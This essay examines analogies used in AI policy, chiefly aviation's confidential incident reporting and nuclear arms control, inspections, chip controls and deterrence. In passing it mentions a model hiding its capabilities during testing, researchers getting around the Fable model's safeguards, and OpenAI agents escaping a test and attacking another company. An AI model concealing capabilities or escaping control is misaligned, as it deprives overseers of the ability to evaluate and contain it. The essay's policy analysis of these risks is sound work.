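Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught a Harvard course meant to keep future policymakers from "being led astray by a mistaken analogy", as a colleague who later taught with May told the Harvard Kennedy School. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) grew out of the course and contains nearly a dozen short methods for officials who have to decide quickly.

*A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes the main method. Officials first sort their beliefs about the present situation into what is known, unclear and presumed. When somebody brings up an earlier case, the officials list how it resembles the present one and how it differs. May advised them to keep discussing it until they had at least three likenesses and three differences. Reid had more than three likenesses, so reaching that number can't show that an analogy is good. It makes sense as a minimum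 effort, since an official who can't name three differences between two situations probably doesn't know much about one of them. The sorting seems more valuable, because an analogy often supplies the presumptions without anyone noticing. In a one-page summary of the method, NASA's history office adds that officials should ask "What is the story?" instead of "What is the problem?", and should state the odds of various outcomes.

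Neustadt and May's main success story was the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President John F. Kennedy's advisers dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade, from which they learned little. They kept one with Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade Kennedy not to order a sudden air strike on Cuba. That comparison was about the sort of attack an American president morally should not launch, so most differences between Cuba and Hawaii didn't affect it. Donato concedes that crediting the use of history with ending the crisis would be simplistic. The evidence for the method is generally thin because it consists mostly of episodes that Neustadt and May chose already knowing how each had turned out.

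The best of their questions came from Russell Alexander, a public health professor. In 1976, when US officials were considering vaccinating the whole country against swine flu, he asked what information would make them change their minds. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *Reflections*, made the question more demanding by asking what evidence, about which things and by when, would lead officials to change course, and what they would do then. They thought stating probabilities might be even better, since two people who give different numbers have to explain why. But doctors disliked putting numbers on their judgments, so Neustadt and Fineberg recommended Alexander's question as the nearest substitute. They also suggested that officials could have agreed in advance on an event that would trigger the larger program.

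The Strategist also recommends asking what new evidence would make the analogy itself implausible. An official who discovers that her comparison was poor may still have other good reasons for the policy.

### The procedure

The philosophers' conditions and the historians' questions fit into one procedure with six steps.

1. State the lesson in a sentence that could turn out to be false, and include who should do what.
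2. State why the lesson held in the source case.
3. Check the history, because the familiar version may credit the wrong cause.
4. List the differences between source and target, and keep only those that touch the reason from step 2. Note whether each is known, unclear or presumed.
5. Find a rival source case with the opposite lesson, and work out which of the two the target resembles in the respect that matters.
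6. Restate the argument without the source case, and say what evidence would change the recommendation.

Arguments about analogies usually begin at step 4 and can go on for a long time, because any two things differ in countless ways. Step 2 determines which of those differences matter. If the history in step 3 contradicts the reason given in step 2, the assessor has to find a better reason before continuing.

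### How confidential reporting works in aviation

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in exactly the same way, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Connell, 2011), a presentation by the NASA official who ran the reporting system that followed. In spring 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a program for reporting hazards and mistakes. The FAA soon decided that more people would take part if the reports went to another agency, and NASA agreed to receive them.

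The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. Suppose a pilot descends below the altitude that a controller assigned to her. She sends NASA a report, and NASA returns the strip with her name on it as a receipt and keeps no copy. The FAA has promised not to ask for the report or use it against her. If it learns of the violation in some other way, it can still find that she broke the rules, but it won't fine her or suspend her license as long as she meets four conditions:

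- She acted inadvertently.
- The incident involved no crime or accident and did not reveal that she was unqualified to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- She sent the report within ten days.

SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* explains that the immunity is meant to encourage reports of lapses that might otherwise go undiscovered.

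Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and they may telephone the reporter before removing the reporter's identifying details. If they see a hazard, they warn whoever can fix it. By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports and sent out 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. One alert in 2023 concerned confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, which agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. NASA could not have ordered the change, because the system has no power to correct hazards itself.

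### The lesson and its history

People who want a similar system for AI can draw the lesson that governments should set up a reporting body separate from any regulator. Employees of AI companies could report failures to it in confidence and without punishment, so that others would learn of hazards in time to fix them. They can give four reasons why this worked in aviation: reporters had immunity, the recipient was independent of the regulator, near misses were frequent and had the same causes as crashes, and pilots had a personal interest in safety because they were on the plane.

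The history supports some of these reasons better than others. According to NASA's timeline, United shared its crew's misunderstanding, but only within the company. The crash that led to the system is therefore poor evidence for immunity, since somebody had already reported the hazard and the report never reached TWA. A recipient that passed warnings from one airline to its competitors would have helped.

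The pilots' own exposure to harm also matters less than one might expect. Fear for their lives may make pilots keener to report, but air traffic controllers, dispatchers and mechanics send reports too, even though they are on the ground when a plane crashes.

It is harder to say how many crashes the system has prevented. The number of reports doesn't show this, because a rise could mean that flying has become more dangerous, that more planes are flying or that more people trust the system. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and 106,087 in 2023. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but airlines also acquired better warning devices and training in those years. The individual alerts are more convincing evidence, because in cases like the taxiway, a hazard can be traced from the report to the repair. They show that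 the system finds hazards worth fixing, which is enough to justify a trial in another field.

### What changes when the reporter works for an AI company

The table sets the two cases side by side, as Hesse recommended, and adds Neustadt and May's labels for what people know about the AI case.

| Aviation | AI | Status of the AI entry |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot fears losing her license, and the agency that could take it promises not to | An engineer fears her employer, which no agency's promise binds | Known, though how many stay silent for this reason is unclear |
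| NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands | A handful of companies build frontier models, so details may identify the source | Presumed |
| Near misses are common and have the same causes as crashes | Small failures are common, but they may not have the same causes as a disaster | Unclear |
| Pilots are on the plane | Engineers are seldom the ones their model harms | Known, but minor |

The difference in the first row weakens the lesson most. Immunity works in aviation because the FAA gives up a punishment it would otherwise impose. An engineer at an AI company has no government license to lose. She may fear being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and she may own stock that would fall if her report became public. Her company fears customers' lawsuits and bad publicity. A federal agency can't remove any of these risks by announcing a policy. The federal government's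 review of frontier models before release is also voluntary, so a company that skips it faces no penalty for the government to waive.

A law could forbid companies to retaliate against employees who report. That might be a good idea, but it would be a whistleblower law, and NASA (2017) states that its own system is not for whistleblowing or enforcement. The aviation system therefore provides almost no evidence about such protection, and anyone who wants it for AI employees needs evidence from places that have tried it. The FAA's waiver also covers only inadvertent violations, such as a pilot misreading an instrument. On the same terms, it would not cover a company that deliberately releases a model despite worrying test results.

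The independent recipient carries over much better. People speak more freely to someone who can't punish them, whether they fly airliners or train models, and competing companies need a go-between that isn't a competitor. The FAA reimburses NASA for most of the cost, but NASA itself pays for the system's director to protect its independence. A body that depended on money from AI companies would need a similar arrangement.

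Keeping the reports anonymous would be harder than in aviation. An odd failure during the training of a frontier model might be traceable to a single team, whereas a mistake at an unnamed airline could fit many pilots. The recipient could wait and combine several reports before publishing, though this would lose speed and detail. It could also warn the other developers privately, which would have been enough to help TWA in 1974.

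Near misses are the least certain part of the comparison. The United and TWA crews made the same mistake, and the difference in outcome was largely luck. Some AI failures are probably similar. A misunderstood instruction that leads one AI agent to delete a customer's files could do far more harm in an agent that runs a power station. But a near miss is useful only if somebody notices it. A pilot usually finds out that she was at the wrong altitude, but an engineer may never learn that a model concealed what it could do during a test. A voluntary reporting system is therefore likely to miss the failure that worries many experts most. Warnings may also become useless sooner, because companies replace their models within months, while a confusing taxiway stays where it is for years. However, a company can keep a complete record of what its model did, which is better evidence than a tired pilot's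 memory. If regulators could inspect those records, they would depend less on people's willingness to report their own mistakes.

### A rival case, and the argument without airplanes

Employees of General Motors knew for years about a faulty ignition switch that could shut off the engine of a moving car and disable its airbags. The company didn't recall the cars until 2014, after people had died. US law already required it to report safety defects to the regulator, which fined it for reporting late. The usual lesson, the opposite of aviation's, is that a company that profits from silence should have to report under its own name and be fined if it doesn't.

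The two lessons conflict only if AI incidents are all of one kind. The pilot in the aviation case reports her own mistake, which perhaps nobody else saw, so the authorities depend on her willingness to report it. General Motors had records and engineers' reports about its own product, which investigators could obtain afterward. An engineer who accidentally gave an AI agent the wrong permissions resembles the pilot, while a company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model it is already selling resembles General Motors. Aviation makes much the same distinction, though people who cite it as a model of trust tend to leave this out. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with names attached and keeps only the other reports confidential.

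The argument no longer depends on the comparison with aviation. Employees of AI companies see failures that outsiders don't. Some of those failures will recur elsewhere, because AI companies build similar systems in similar ways. Some employees and companies don't report failures because they fear the consequences. More of them would report to a body that can't punish them and doesn't pass on their names, and that body could warn other companies. Governments should therefore fund such a body on a trial basis, and should separately require companies to report serious harm.

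All but one of the premises are now about AI, and people can check them by asking employees or comparing failures across companies. The exception, that people report more to someone who can't punish them, still depends on experience in other fields. Britain set up a confidential aviation system in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997, but these add little evidence to the first system because they are also in aviation. Results from another industry would be stronger evidence. NASA (2021) has presented its model for use in other fields in a briefing on cybersecurity, which is much closer to AI than aviation is.

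A government could answer Alexander's question before the trial starts. It might decide, for example, to end the trial after two years and work on compulsory reporting instead if the body had received hardly any reports of problems that the other developers didn't already know about, or if outsiders had repeatedly identified the company behind a report. The number of reports alone shouldn't determine whether the trial continues, for the same reason that it doesn't measure aviation safety. Counting AI incidents the way health agencies count disease cases is a different project with its own difficulties.

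### The case for dropping analogies

If the final argument doesn't rely on the source case, it is fair to ask why anyone should use one. The computer scientist Boaz Barak comes close to saying that nobody should in his 2023 essay *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*. He argues that modern AI is a fundamentally new kind of thing, that nobody understands it well enough to predict it by comparison, and that a general audience will read too much into any comparison.

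He gives the "stochastic parrot" as an example. The label is literally true in that developers train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was only slightly better at this than a version about a thirteenth of its size, with roughly a 17.7% chance of guessing correctly compared with 14%. But it got 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right, while the smaller one got 9.2%. Somebody who thought of both as parrots would have expected them to have similar abilities and missed this important difference.

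Barak also reports a failure of one of his own metaphors. He had argued that human learning was a better metaphor for modern AI than statistics. People learn best when they start with easy material, so his metaphor suggested that training an AI system in the same order should help a lot. When he wrote the essay, he had not yet seen a convincing demonstration that it did.

He uses metaphors in his own teaching and research and doesn't want to abolish them. He advises replacing "AI is like X" with "This aspect of AI is like X", or with a statement about certain systems used in a certain way. This is good advice, and step 1 requires more or less the same. The objection that AI is new is strongest against comparisons that predict how AI systems will behave, like the two he describes. It is weaker against the aviation comparison, which is mainly about employees who fear for their jobs and companies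 that don't talk to their competitors, since neither problem is new. His point about ignorance is harder to answer, because in step 4 an assessor can find only the relevant differences that somebody already understands, and with AI there may be important ones that nobody understands.

The usual reply is that policymakers will use analogies whatever anyone tells them. The Strategist quotes Ashton Carter, a former US defense secretary, who called historical reasoning "the dominant mental methodology of real policymakers", and agrees with Neustadt and May that the sensible course is to help policymakers reason from history better. It also cites a study in which historical analogies raised public support for a foreign policy action by about 7 percent, which gives politicians a reason to keep using them even if their advisers stop. Donato goes further, arguing that officials would be worse off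 without lessons from history because the past is the only record of what has worked.

Officials will use analogies anyway, which is a good reason to have a procedure but doesn't make any particular analogy better. Donato's reason is stronger, and the reporting example supports it. Without the aviation case, few people would have thought of giving the reports to an agency with no power to punish, and there would be much less reason to believe it works. Barak's warning applies more to what happens later, when someone repeats "AI needs what aviation has" to people who have never heard of the four conditions on immunity or the rule that names stay on accident reports.

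## Test the comparison with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons seem to have become the leading comparison for AI, according to a September 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, a website about defense and strategy. Elon Musk has called AI much more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his employees, according to Minval Politika's Russian version of a *Foreign Affairs* article.

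People who accept the comparison use it to support very different policies. Some want an international inspection agency, others want control over chips, and a few want rival powers to threaten each other's data centers. Some want a national crash program, while others want international ownership of the technology. Each proposal relies on a different part of nuclear history, so the comparison can support one proposal even if it doesn't support another.

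Hatz sorted the 43 works in her review by the problem they address. One group goes back to the 1940s, when scientists and governments first tried to control a technology whose consequences they could only guess at. Another deals with rivalry between states and borrows ideas such as deterrence. A third proposes international bodies and treaties. The newest covers safety rules within one country and draws more on nuclear power stations than on bombs.

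The lessons from nuclear power stations partly apply to AI. Nuclear regulators make an operator show that its plant keeps certain risks below a fixed limit, and Wasil and colleagues, one of the teams in the review, want AI developers to do the same. It makes sense to put the burden on the operator because it knows the plant best and profits from running it, and an AI company is in the same position with its models. But engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail because they have records of thousands of pumps. Nobody has such a record for AI models that help an attacker or deceive their developers, so a regulator could demand proof of safety but be unable to say what evidence would be enough.

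### An agency that inspects

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also described it as a guide, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Stated as a testable claim, the lesson is that an international agency with inspectors could stop any country from secretly building a dangerous AI system.

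The IAEA mainly inspects material. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and they must declare all their uranium and plutonium. Inspectors look for missing material by comparing a plant's records with what they find there, measuring samples, sealing containers and reviewing camera footage. The agency estimates that a country could make its first bomb from about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

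This works because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without such material, and producing it takes large, specialized plants. The material is also radioactive, so a cloth wiped across a surface can pick up particles that reveal what a plant has been making.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a weaker record than many people who cite it suggest. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors visited the sites that Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons program. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council but can't punish anyone. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, adds that creating any international nuclear authority took more than a decade after World War II. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she writes that President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953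 partly to make nuclear technology respectable and to claim leadership in it. States adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones available. The history therefore supports the more modest conclusion that inspections make cheating slower and easier to notice.

An AI agency could inspect data centers to count chips, compare electricity use with a company's records, and check whether a very large training run had taken place. It would have more trouble finding out what the model can do. Plutonium has the same properties in every country, but inspectors would have to test each model to discover its abilities, and they might not think of the right test.

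A larger problem is that the IAEA's compulsory inspections apply to countries that have agreed not to have nuclear weapons, while the United States, Russia and China let inspectors see only the civilian sites they choose to offer. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so an AI agency on the same terms would have no power to inspect those developers without their governments' consent.

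Arms control between the superpowers is a closer source case. In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range land-based missiles, and each let the other station inspectors outside one of its missile factories. The Soviet factory still made a permitted missile that closely resembled a banned one, so the Americans X-rayed some of the containers leaving it. Hickey, another researcher in Hatz's review, concludes from this treaty that AI agreements will depend on finding technical ways to distinguish permitted systems from restricted ones.

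Critics doubt that such ways exist. Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero argue in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that a power station can run without the enrichment or reprocessing that a bomb requires, but that the same AI model can help a chemist design a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent. Röhrlich answers that the line between civilian and military nuclear technology wasn't obvious either, because most proliferation crises were disputes about where it lay. She is right about the history, but once diplomats agree on an enrichment limit, inspectors can measure whether a plant exceeds it. If diplomats agreed to ban AI models that are "dangerous at chemistry", inspectors would still need a way to measure how dangerous a model is.

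Klyman and Piliero would rather start from the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which limits what warships do near each other but not how many each side may own. The agreement also requires each side to announce dangerous maneuvers in advance, and Klyman and Piliero suggest similar notice of dangerous AI incidents or large training runs. Such an agreement would need fewer inspectors than an AI version of the IAEA. It would also do less, since a country that wanted to hide a training run could fail to announce it.

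### Chips as uranium

If inspectors can't easily see what a model does, governments can try to control what developers need to build it. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that chips give governments a way to control AI that data and algorithms don't, because chips are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a few manufacturers buy those machines. Klyman and Piliero reject most of the nuclear comparison but accept this part. They estimate that the United States and China together control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

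Mauricio Baker drew a related conclusion in 2023 from the successes and failures of nuclear verification. According to Hatz, he thought governments might be able to make AI agreements no harder to verify than the nuclear agreements they had already handled. They would have to focus on things they can check, such as chips, and develop the technical methods and institutions beforehand. Evidence that governments can't verify AI agreements today doesn't refute this claim, because it is about what they could do with preparation.

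Both arguments rely on the logic of controlling a scarce input and don't require chips to resemble uranium in other ways. Sastry and colleagues themselves noted that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that a trained model can spread in a way that a bomb can't. The second difference weakens the comparison more. A country with one bomb needs more uranium or plutonium to make a second, but someone with one copy of a model's weights can make a thousand copies without further training. Controlling chips can therefore limit who trains a powerful model, but it does much less to limit who obtains one after training.

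The amount of input a builder needs also changes faster for AI than for nuclear weapons. Physics determines how much plutonium goes into a bomb, and the amount has changed little over the decades. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls every year, as researchers find better algorithms and data.

### How fast the requirement falls

The older standard estimate is that the required training compute fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests of AI on a common scale, estimates about sixfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extreme risks from AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and finds a fall of between 16-fold and 60-fold a year.

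These rates compound, so the differences between them soon become enormous.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute needed | Share of the original compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Older standard estimate | 3-fold | 1/9 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | about 6-fold | about 1/36 |
| MIRI, low end | 16-fold | 1/256 |
| MIRI, high end | 60-fold | 1/3,600 |

A reader of the LessWrong post objected that the high figures depend mainly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Anyone who reached the same level later would look very efficient by comparison. The objection seems fair if 60-fold is meant to measure how quickly the best methods improve. It matters less to a government that wants to know how soon others can match a particular model, since they can match a wastefully trained model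 sooner. Even if efficiency improves only threefold a year, a limit on compute that seems strict today will be loose within a few years.

The largest recent models don't always need record amounts of compute either. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable anywhere. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, required companies to report models trained with more operations than that, so it would miss most of these Claude models if it were still in force.

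The cost of using a model is falling too, which matters for misuse because an attacker has to run a model but doesn't have to train it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate varies widely between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold for another. In Epoch's own example, a PhD-level science test, the cost fell much faster than its average. Answering a question at 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

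Chip controls can still be useful despite these figures. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to try out new algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes in its model the plausible assumption that a slowdown in compute also slows the improvement of algorithms. The usual counterexample is the Chinese company DeepSeek. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls reduced the compute available to Chinese companies but points out that DeepSeek still built highly competitive models.

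How much the falling compute requirement matters depends on what the controls are for. If the US government wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, a lower requirement helps both sides, and the side with more chips can still train the better model. If the aim is to keep everyone from building a model that can design a biological weapon, the controls can only delay it, because the compute needed for that ability keeps falling. The November 2026 chip rule has the first aim. The comparison with uranium suggests the second, since uranium safeguards are meant to keep additional countries from getting a bomb at all.

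### The two models that Washington withdrew

Critics of the nuclear comparison often say that governments could control nuclear technology because it was physical, but that they cannot control software. The US government's actions in June 2026 were a rough test of this claim.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company may have had only ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone that evening.

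The government acted after researchers, reportedly from Amazon, found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could turn the model into a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic disagreed, writing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had uncovered a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders sided with the company.

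The Commerce Department let some American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable became available again on July 1, after nineteen days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on future releases. The department kept the right to reconsider, according to Frenkel and Swanson in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. Around the same time, OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and at first gave it only to a small group of vetted partners, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

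Governments can therefore control some software. One government made two of the world's most capable models unavailable everywhere within hours, which no safeguards agency has ever done with a country's uranium. It could do this because both models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that users abroad can use a model but never possess it. A supplier that has shipped nuclear fuel to another country can't disable it remotely, so in this respect a hosted model is easier to control than uranium.

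But a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, as Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A letter like the one Anthropic received would not delete the copies. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that removing the safeguards from such a model takes little money or expertise. In 2025, the best open models that could run on a gaming computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the most capable models, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. If that still holds, switching off a hosted model delays the spread of its abilities by about a year.

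The episode was also an easy test. Anthropic obeyed at once, and the government didn't have to deal with a thief who had copied the weights or a company outside American jurisdiction. There is also no public evidence that the shutdown prevented an attack. If Anthropic was right about the other models, an attacker could have used one of them during those nineteen days.

Export law was a poor fit for controlling access to an AI model. It deals mainly with things that leave the country, and Rozenshtein notes that the government had never before enforced it for this purpose. It also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But in 2016 the Commerce Department said that potential access alone doesn't count, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The government could respond that a rival can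 question a model millions of times and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay argues that this is unconvincing, because the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, from which a patient engineer can also reconstruct the original code.

A law written for the purpose could avoid these problems, and with the following limits it would resemble a product recall more than a nuclear treaty. The Atlantic Council article proposes requiring the government to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it suspends a public model, and having emergency orders expire after thirty days unless new evidence justifies renewing them.

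### Custody and the person who decides

The June episode is relevant to two of the three nuclear parallels that the War on the Rocks essay examines. One is "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. The essay objects that an army guards its warheads and hopes never to use them, while an AI company makes money by getting as many people as possible to use its models. The objection is sound, so the comparison is more useful for unreleased models than for products. A company can lock up the weights of an unreleased model much as an army locks up a warhead, but it can't keep everyone away from a model while selling access to it. Control can fail even before release, as it did in July when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company.

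The essay also compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. These executives, too, make decisions alone that could harm millions of people, though the harm would come later and through other people's misuse of AI. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers may refuse an illegal order. The essay finds no such checks on the executives, who answer mainly to investors.

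That was somewhat too strong by September, since the government had already overruled one of these executives in an evening, though it used criteria that nobody outside government had seen. Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that export rules for computing hardware have long used published limits, so companies could tell in advance whether a rule applied to them. Because the June order had no such limits, it mostly moved an unaccountable decision from a company to a government department.

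### Deterrence by sabotage

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept enough nuclear weapons safe from surprise attack, many of them on submarines, to destroy the other even after being struck first. Neither had a reason to start a war, because doing so would have been suicidal. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the idea to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If a country sees that a rival is close to building an AI system capable of dominating all other countries, it can sabotage the project, for example by attacking the rival's data centers. If each side knows the other would do this, neither should expect to win by racing ahead alone. In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a former nuclear war planner similarly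 recommends making sabotage a credible risk for any nation that makes a reckless bid for superintelligence.

The idea has some strengths. Large data centers are expensive, immobile and hard to hide, and a state that feared domination by a rival might well attack one even if nobody had named the strategy. But several of the conditions that made nuclear deterrence stable are missing.

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a country threatening sabotage has to recognize a dangerous AI project before it is finished. Some of the evidence is inside laboratories, and the size of a data center becomes a less useful guide as more progress comes from better algorithms. The threat is useless if the country waits too long, but striking too early may start a war over a project that was never going to succeed.

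Sabotage also differs from mutual assured destruction in its timing. Under mutual assured destruction, each side could wait because its weapons would survive a first strike, whereas a country that relies on sabotage has to strike first. That makes Israel's 1981 air raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor a closer comparison than the superpower standoff. The raid destroyed the reactor, but some historians think it led Saddam Hussein to start the larger secret program that inspectors later missed. A developer that expects sabotage could likewise spread its work across many sites, or keep copies of the model weights in places that no one would bomb.

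The threat may not be credible either. In another work that Hatz reviews, Seth Baum and colleagues also reason from deterrence. But they want states to threaten retaliation for attacks on their AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers can coexist. If those threats worked, they would deter the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on. Both proposals use the language of nuclear strategy, so using it doesn't show which of them would work.

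The Townhall version departs from nuclear deterrence because its author also wants the United States to defend its own models and infrastructure. Nuclear deterrence was mutual because both sides stayed vulnerable, which is partly why the superpowers signed a treaty in 1972 limiting their missile defenses. A country that protects its own data centers while threatening the other side's is trying to win the race.

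The success of nuclear deterrence is also less certain than it looks. No nuclear war has happened in eighty years, but there have been close calls. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* recalls the magazine's warning in August 1945 that humanity would eventually destroy itself unless an international body controlled the bomb, and notes that if the warning came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. People can call deterrence during the Cold War a success only because it didn't fail completely.

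Hendrycks and colleagues have given governments a useful name for one way an AI race could lead to conflict. Their idea would be more convincing as a plan for preventing that conflict if the two sides had agreed which projects would justify sabotage and could reliably detect them. But two governments that could agree on that could probably also agree to limit the projects directly.

### The Manhattan Project

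The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 that the government fund a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The comparison implies that a government can beat a dangerous rival to a decisive technology by concentrating money and scientists on it.

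The Manhattan Project succeeded because physicists had good reason to think a bomb was possible, they could tell when they had one, and only a government would pay for it. The last condition does not hold for AI. Companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two, according to Klyman and Piliero, and companies are now investing hundreds of billions of dollars. A government AI project would have to duplicate their work, pay for it or take it over. It would also have no obvious end point. The 1945 test showed that the bomb worked, but there may be no single day on which a country has "acquired" advanced AI and can stop.

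The history also shows that a race can outlast the reason for starting it, which people who call for such a program tend to leave out. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written by the physicist Leo Szilárd, which said that Germany might be working on a bomb. That fear was reasonable at the time. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that the German program was nowhere near a bomb, but the American project continued. Einstein later called signing the letter his biggest regret, according to War on the Rocks. A government that begins an AI program because of China should decide beforehand what intelligence about China would make it stop.

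Some people hope that a leading country could keep its best AI methods secret and use its lead to make the technology safe. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts it, because Soviet spies got into even the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. According to Hatz, Ord expects important AI ideas to leak at a similar rate, leaving very little time for safety research. His argument applies even more strongly to today's AI companies, which are more open than a wartime military project. It would be weaker if the leading developer's advantage came mostly from computing power, because spies can't carry away the chips.

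The economic historian Adam Tooze argues more generally, in *Against historic normalization* (2026), that people facing an uncertain future choose historical comparisons that imply a comforting end. Someone who calls AI a nuclear arms race, for instance, may be thinking of a race that governments managed and the West won. His argument fits well with how officials use the Manhattan Project, which in popular memory ends in victory. It doesn't fit everyone who makes nuclear comparisons, since Szilárd's admirers are more likely to remember him as a man whose warnings failed.

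### The Baruch Plan

For a few years after the war, governments considered a much more radical solution. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control the raw materials and hold a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

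People draw opposite conclusions from this. The Townhall author thinks the plan failed because the leading country would not give up its superiority on a promise, and he infers that nobody should ask the United States to freeze AI development while China continues. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They infer that rivals will not consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead.

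Both can find support in the plan because of the order of its steps. The United States would not disarm until controls were in place, and the Soviet Union would not accept controls while the United States was still armed. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study of the period Hatz also covers, add excessive secrecy, concerns about sovereignty and domestic politics to the causes. With only one case, it is impossible to tell which of these causes was decisive. The common ground is that an agreement between unequal rivals needs steps that don't require either side to go first on trust, which is sensible advice for AI even without the history.

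Looking at the Non-Proliferation Treaty is more useful than arguing further about 1946. The treaty largely succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed. Boudreaux and colleagues think this was possible because by the 1960s both superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. The treaty also required much less of them, since they kept their own weapons. On this view, the United States and China will probably not agree on serious limits until both believe that unrestrained AI threatens them too. The dialogue they agreed to in September 2026 might reveal whether they believe this, but it is not evidence that they already do.

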